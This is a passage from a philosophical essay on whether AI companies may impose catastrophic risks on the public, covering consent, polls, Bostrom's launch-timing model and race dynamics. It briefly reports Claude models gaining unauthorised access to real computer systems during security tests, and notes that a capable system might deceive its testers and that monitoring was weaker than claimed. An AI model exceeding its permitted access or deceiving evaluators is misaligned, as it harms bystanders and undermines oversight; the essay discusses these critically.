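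Faust parameters also vary from person to person. Aaronson can accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for himself, but a company cannot expose him to that risk without also exposing people who would accept only a thousandth of it. If the most cautious person decides for everybody, we are back to the society of stalemates. Otherwise, the companies need some sign that the public as a whole has accepted the risk.

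### Users and bystanders

Millions of people have chosen to use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024 and that about one in four American adults now use chatbots every day. Users accept a company's terms when they open an account, and they know, or ought to know, that a chatbot can give a wrong answer. A user who spoils dinner by following a chatbot's bad recipe took that risk herself.

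She did not take the risk that a stranger will use next year's model to design a virus. Cancelling her account would leave her just as exposed to it, so having an account can't distinguish people who accept the risk from people who don't. She also knows too little to accept it. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Even a user who had read all of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

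Hansson's later work requires only that people accept a system by using its advantages. Daily chatbot users may seem to meet that condition, though their use is not a sign that they approve of the direction AI is taking. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it was getting worse. A clerk who uses a chatbot because her employer expects it may dislike the whole industry.

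Bystanders haven't even accepted terms of service, and avoiding every AI product doesn't protect them from exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. The company then rightly notified everyone affected, but nobody can consent to something that has already happened.

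### Silence

The fact that most people have never complained to an AI company does not show that they accept the risk. Silence can express consent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. The members have then agreed, because they all heard the question, could easily have spoken and knew that an objection would count. No AI company has asked everyone for objections, and an objection from a farmer in Peru would not stop anything.

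Objections from much better-placed people have not stopped the AI race either. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed within hours and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues because each company and government fears that a rival will gain the lead if it slows down first. If even the heads of the companies cannot end the race by objecting to it, we can infer very little about consent from everyone else's silence.

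### Permission from elected governments

Governments accept risks on their citizens' behalf whenever they license a medicine or a power station, and citizens who dislike the result can vote against them. Häggström thinks consent to AI should be collective in the same way. He agrees with Hansson that individual vetoes would block any large engineering project, and that the term "informed consent" is misleading when people cannot opt out. He asks instead for elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed, and he saw nothing like this in 2025.

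The American elections of November 2026 came a little closer to putting AI risk to a vote, since data centres had become a prominent issue in several major races. But many voters trusted neither party on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by the AP-NORC research centre in which 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. An elected government can have authority even when people think it incompetent, so these figures don't invalidate its permission, but they make that permission poor evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

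American voters also can't accept a risk for the roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI. Its members could hear evidence from all sides before deciding, which would make them better informed than most voters. But eight billion people would not have authorised them, so their approval would mainly be good evidence of what ordinary people would accept after thinking it over. That would still be worth more than the industry's approval. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down.

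### What people say in surveys

Surveys come closest to asking people directly. The AP-NORC poll covered 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives its results for each answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results for a similar question, and Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development.

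| Poll | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Ortutay and Sanders) | How fast AI is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Fox News, registered voters | How fast the use of AI is moving | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |

Another 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". This may be why a smaller share called the pace about right than in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everybody chose one of the three answers. The share who said "too fast" hardly changes with the wording. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) gave that answer, and YouGov (2026) also found majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

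The people polled weren't asked whether they accept a chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about her job and willing to see the same models arrive five years later. Someone who thinks the pace is about right hasn't agreed to a 2 per cent chance of extinction, because no interviewer mentioned that figure. The polls therefore can't establish that most people have refused the risk, but companies can't use them to claim that most people have accepted it.

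The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asked more pointed questions. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The wording probably raised both figures, because few people like to oppose safety. Respondents ranked the companies fourth among those who should decide about development, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. A majority nevertheless expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, but expecting this to happen regardless of what they want does not amount to agreeing to it.

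In October 2025 the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. None of the companies has made public support a condition of going ahead. The statement does not define "strong". Requiring only a bare majority would leave billions of people exposed against their will, and unanimity is impossible, so the signatories would have to choose a threshold in between. On current American figures, support would fall short of any threshold in that range.

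Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence, but he claims this only for the West. One of his two sources reports that the British public wants stricter rules on AI than its government does. Polls in America and Britain are weak evidence of what people in India or Nigeria would agree to, and a halt based on Western opinion alone would also be imposed on people who had not been asked.

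### Technologies nobody agreed to

A defender of the companies can accept all of this and reply that no major technology ever had the consent of each person it affected. Nobody held a vote before the first cars or power stations appeared. Even a risk to the whole planet has a precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström quotes their report, which found this very unlikely but called further work highly desirable. The test went ahead without the public knowing about the risk.

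The history is accurate, and it is a good argument against requiring everyone's permission, which Häggström does not demand either. It is a weaker defence of building AI without any form of public agreement. Citizens never consented to the first car, but cars arrived slowly enough for towns to respond to accidents with speed limits, and people have had a century to object and change the law. They may be able to respond to AI in the same way if the harm is fraud or lost jobs, but nobody could change the law after an extinction or a permanent loss of control. The nuclear test also risked harm that nobody could have corrected afterwards, and few people would consider it a good example of how to treat the public.

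Amodei raises a different difficulty, which is that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits. People with incurable diseases haven't agreed to wait for cures, just as the rest of us haven't agreed to the danger. Their loss would be real, but Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose on them, and a company doesn't impose a risk by not building AI. A dying patient may find that distinction hard to accept, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Either way, a company that appeals to patients' needs, or to the history of the car, is claiming that it may go ahead without the public's agreement, and it needs a separate argument for that claim.

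## Could AI developers justify the risks they impose?

An AI company that wants to proceed without the public's agreement could appeal to the reciprocal-benefit rule. Under this rule, the driver may pass the stranger's house without asking her if traffic belongs to a fair system that works to her advantage, and the company could try to argue the same for everyone it endangers. Hansson devised the rule for cars and factories, and his 2004 paper doesn't mention AI. Applying it to AI companies extends his argument, and he might not accept every step.

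### What the public gets in exchange

Almost any adult may drive, but only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems. A farmer in Peru can't expose those companies to risks comparable to the ones they impose on the farmer. Saeri and colleagues found a similar separation when they surveyed experts, who considered some people most vulnerable to AI risks but held others responsible for dealing with those risks.

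The company's argument could still succeed, because Hansson's rule doesn't require people to face the same risk. The farmer can take part in the exchange by receiving better medicines, just as a baby benefits from traffic without driving. The risk of extinction is also less one-sided than the risk from a chemical plant, because the heads of the AI companies would die too. But unlike the farmer, they chose the risk and may make a fortune from it.

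The company will find it harder to show that the exchange requires this particular risk. People can benefit from traffic without allowing drunk driving, and they could likewise keep the AI products they already have if companies stopped building more dangerous ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. If the agreement is workable, the company can't use the benefits of today's chatbots to justify the risk from next year's model. It has to appeal to benefits that only more capable systems could bring.

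### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it she will die within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system that did what we wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

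Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

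that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that we should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

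(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the result is about 19 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, we should wait only eight months. After that, another year of research would make the launch about two percentage points safer, but as many people would lose their chance of a long life by dying before it.

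I think this calculation exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. His formula uses 2.5 per cent a year, because it turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant risk of death for everyone. If we use 0.8 per cent, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right rate would be somewhat higher, but the wait would still last years rather than months.

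In the simplest of Bostrom's later models, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or value extra years less when a life is already long, and shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

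### Does each person gain?

Hansson's rule requires a benefit to each person exposed, and some people can lose even when there is a gain on average. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. The table applies his first calculation to three people with invented life expectancies. It shows the highest probability of immediate death at which a launch would still lengthen each person's expected life.

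| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success gives 1,400 years | Limit if success adds only 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | 8 | 99% | 71% |
| An average person | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| A small child | 75 | 95% | 21% |

If Bostrom is right about the 1,400 years, the launch is good for all three at almost any risk. If the gain is only 20 years, a launch with a 25 per cent risk would be good for the two adults but bad for the child. Under Hansson's rule the company has the burden of proof, so it would have to show which benefit to expect, not just that a benefit is possible. Häggström likewise thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

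The figures also rely on a comparison between the launch and a world that never has superintelligence. This is like comparing the chemical plant with life outside society, which made almost any system look advantageous. A patient may be right to choose an operation with a 90 per cent chance of killing her if the alternative is certain death, but not if she can wait a year for a surgeon who loses one patient in ten.

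Other critics object to measuring people's advantage in years. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic points out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no evidence, but the claim is plausible. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. If a company replied that people misunderstand their own interests, it would be overruling them for their own good, and Häggström is unwilling to do that at such a risk.

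Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. In the online discussion, he says he would not argue that this is the correct point of view, though it might be part of a better one. The restriction makes his argument easier to compare with Hansson's rule, which also concerns particular people. But existing people can care about future ones, so extinction could be worse for a grandmother than losing the rest of her own life.

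In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. His first calculation therefore treats a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as a certainty of killing 90 per cent of people, chosen at random. Either would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Most people would call the second plan mass murder. Bostrom has replied to critics that he never meant the calculation to show which risks are acceptable, and that people who care about equality may object to such unequal results. The reply is fair, but it means that a company can't justify a launch simply by showing that everyone's prospects improve.

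A successful launch might also leave people worse off than they are now. One participant in the discussion fears that powerful people will make AI obey them and use it to rule everyone else forever. Another answers that nobody would need servants once machines did everything better, though the first replies that people also enjoy dominating others. Although neither outcome is certain, Bostrom's calculation leaves out any future worse than death. Including one would lower the acceptable risk for everyone who might end up powerless.

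### Who would receive the cures?

Hansson's rule also requires a fair division of the gains. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country and the people who launch the system might gain more than others, but he sets this aside as outside the scope of his paper. So if his argument succeeds, it satisfies only Hansson's fourth rule, which does not require fairness.

He does offer one argument about fairness, which favours speed. On a prioritarian view, the people who count most are often those who would gain the most from cures and can least afford to wait for them. This is a serious reason against a long delay, but poor patients would benefit only if the treatments reached them.

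Suppose that AI could lead to treatments that add 20 years to a person's life, but that developing it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. A company executive with 40 years left is sure to be treated, so her life expectancy rises by 14 years, to 0.9 × 60 = 54. A Peruvian farmer also has 40 years left but only a 10 per cent chance of treatment. Without a catastrophe he can expect 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 years, so with the risk included his life expectancy falls by 2.2 years, to 0.9 × 42 = 37.8. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that unequal access can make a system bad for some people as well as unfair to them.

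*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how gains could become this unequal if a small number of developers captured most of the economic value, or if one country's economy far outgrew the rest of the world's. An AI company might answer that earlier machines also made their owners rich and eventually helped nearly everybody. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred note that people usually consider it permissible to replace workers with machines, largely because automation offers to benefit almost everyone in the long run. A clerk who loses her job to a chatbot, for example, may find another job and enjoy cheaper goods. This can justify ordinary automation, but extinction would leave nobody to receive the long-run benefits, and Hansson's rule requires benefits for more than "almost everyone".

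The companies do worst on Hansson's later requirement that exposed people have as much influence as they could all have without losing the benefits. Everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk of extinction, so nobody can have a veto. But people could have representatives with the power to delay a release, and the cures would still arrive if those representatives used it sparingly. In Bostrom's own models, a short pause is often best, so an advocate of his argument can't say that every delay would destroy the benefits. At present the heads of a few companies have far more influence than the people they expose. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That is one way to correct the imbalance, but Hansson's requirement might allow a less demanding one.

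### Looking back on release, delay and a permanent stop

Even a company that met the reciprocal-benefit rule would have to decide when to release a particular system. Suppose it has built one much more capable than any before. It can release the system now, test it for two more years, or abandon such systems for good. Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection applies to this choice, though he has not published a comparison of these options.

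The company first imagines that it released the system and has lost control of it. The company could tell the people in danger that it expected the system to cure millions of people, but they would ask why it didn't wait. "We thought it would probably be fine" is a poor answer if two more years of testing might have revealed the fault.

If the release goes well, the decision is much easier to defend. It is still open to criticism, because the company, like the engineer whose unreinforced bridge held, would have gambled with other people's lives.

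If two years of tests find nothing and the system turns out to have been safe from the start, a woman whose husband died six months before the cure may ask why the company waited. At the present rate, about 124 million people would die in those two years. The company should not dismiss her, but it can reply that the system might have been dangerous. Even if the launch would have ended all deaths immediately, 0.8 per cent of the population would die during each year of delay. A year of testing that lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would therefore save more of the people now alive, in expectation, than would die because of the delay.

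A permanent stop is hardest to justify if researchers could have made the system safe, but people went on dying of curable diseases for centuries. Bostrom adds that even a temporary halt might go wrong in several ways. Work could move to secret military projects. Faster chips could accumulate during the halt and make progress more explosive once it ended. A halt meant to be brief could become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it.

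Suppose the company grades its options as follows, where a higher number again means that the choice would be harder to defend.

| Decision | If the system was dangerous | If the system was safe | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Test for two years | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 7 | 7 |

With these invented grades, the company should test the system. Better evidence about the danger would change the grades. If the company had excellent reasons to estimate the risk at one in a billion, the 9 might fall to 1, and the company should then release the system.

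The case for testing also depends on the tests being informative. Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a clever enough system might deceive its testers. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four tests out of five. If the company could learn nothing from two years of testing, it would be killing patients only to appear careful. It would then need to find better tests or delay the release further.

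### When nobody is left to judge

Hansson's method doesn't need a survivor to look back, as his imaginary evaluator of radioactive waste shows. The managers can therefore judge a branch that ends in extinction as easily as one that ends in a fire, even though nobody would survive it. They can also look back from a date shortly before the end, when people know what is happening and can still ask why.

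Extinction removes the usual incentive to use the method, which is the prospect of facing real critics. If an AI system killed a thousand people, its developer could expect an investigation and lawsuits, but if it killed everyone, there would be neither. A company that worried only about actual critics would therefore take more care to prevent the smaller disaster. When the risk is extinction, the method works only on people who care about the justification itself. Other developers have to face critics before they release a system, and those critics need the power to stop the release.

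### "Someone else would build it anyway"

A company could concede all of this and still argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because a less careful rival would build the same system. Bostrom takes this danger seriously. The argument is especially persuasive to people who hold what *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls the "dominance doctrine", the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. If they are right, a company that stops could end up under the power of the rival that wins.

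The argument raises the question, which Hansson left open, of whether exposing someone to a risk requires raising the probability of harm or only contributing to it. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 12 per cent chance. If the careful company builds its system and the rival therefore doesn't, the total risk falls. On the first definition, the company hasn't imposed a risk. But someone who poisons a man kills him even if another poisoner would otherwise have done it. I think the company imposes a risk whether or not the rival would have built its system, and the rival's plans can at most help to excuse doing so.

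The excuse works only if the company replaces its rival. If both build their systems and the dangers are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 21 per cent,

which is worse than either system alone. A company that enters the race can also make its rivals hurry, and then even the 12 per cent is partly its own doing.

The claim that rivals would never stop is also doubtful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that care only about their own interests. Each state does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which depends on the gap between their capabilities. The model's risk estimate, 15 per cent, comes from surveys of researchers. The more dangerous the technology is, the more a company needs the excuse that its rivals would continue, but the more reason those rivals also have to stop.

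That helps only if the rival believes the danger is real, and even then it may accept much more risk than everyone else would. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. A government might therefore keep racing at a risk that its citizens, or people in other countries, would reject. An agreement would have to bind states before it was in their own interest to stop.

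*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord considers an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence more plausible than people assume. He expects the danger to become easier to see as AI systems become more capable, if progress is gradual. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, the first company whose systems did so might get years ahead, which would increase the pressure to race. A company that believes this has a reason to seek an agreement early.

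The defence therefore comes with obligations. A company that says it must build a dangerous system because others will should publicly support an enforceable agreement to stop, and should stop if its rivals do. It must also be safer than they are. If it gains a lead, it should be willing to use that time for precautions. If it uses all of the time to start on the next model instead, it can't claim that it leads for the sake of safety. Bostrom finds using a lead for precautions relatively attractive because it needs no new system of enforcement, but he adds that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so there may be little time to use.

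### What would change the answer

On present evidence, I think the companies fail Hansson's rule. They may be able to show that many people stand to gain, but they haven't shown that each person does, that the gains will be fairly shared, or that the people exposed have enough influence.

AI developers would have a considerably stronger case if they made binding promises to share the benefits. If the farmer were as sure of treatment as the executive, the same project would give him 14 extra years too. The promises would have to bind whoever controlled the technology later, because a company that had become more powerful than any government could break them.

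Liability would help with harms that people survive. Full compensation of the kind Endörfer discusses would be a reasonable answer to someone who lost their savings in an AI-enabled fraud. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a disaster that would only bankrupt it. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate.

The worst risks need public control because liability can't deal with them. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave primary responsibility for nearly all AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A public body that could examine a system before release, and block it, would give the people exposed some of the influence they lack. It would also have to answer to people outside the developer's country, because they face the same danger.

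A lower risk would make every other condition easier to meet. At a one in a million chance of catastrophe, even the farmer with poor access to treatment would gain, and few people could reasonably oppose the project. Outside reviewers would need enough access to confirm such a figure, since the public has no reason to accept it from a company that profits from a release.

Other discoveries could strengthen or weaken the case for an early release. If a pandemic or a war threatened humanity and only more capable AI could prevent it, waiting would become more dangerous and a faster release easier to defend. If medicine began to slow ageing without superintelligence, people would gain less from an early launch and could wait longer. Bostrom accepts this too, and longer pauses are then optimal in his models.
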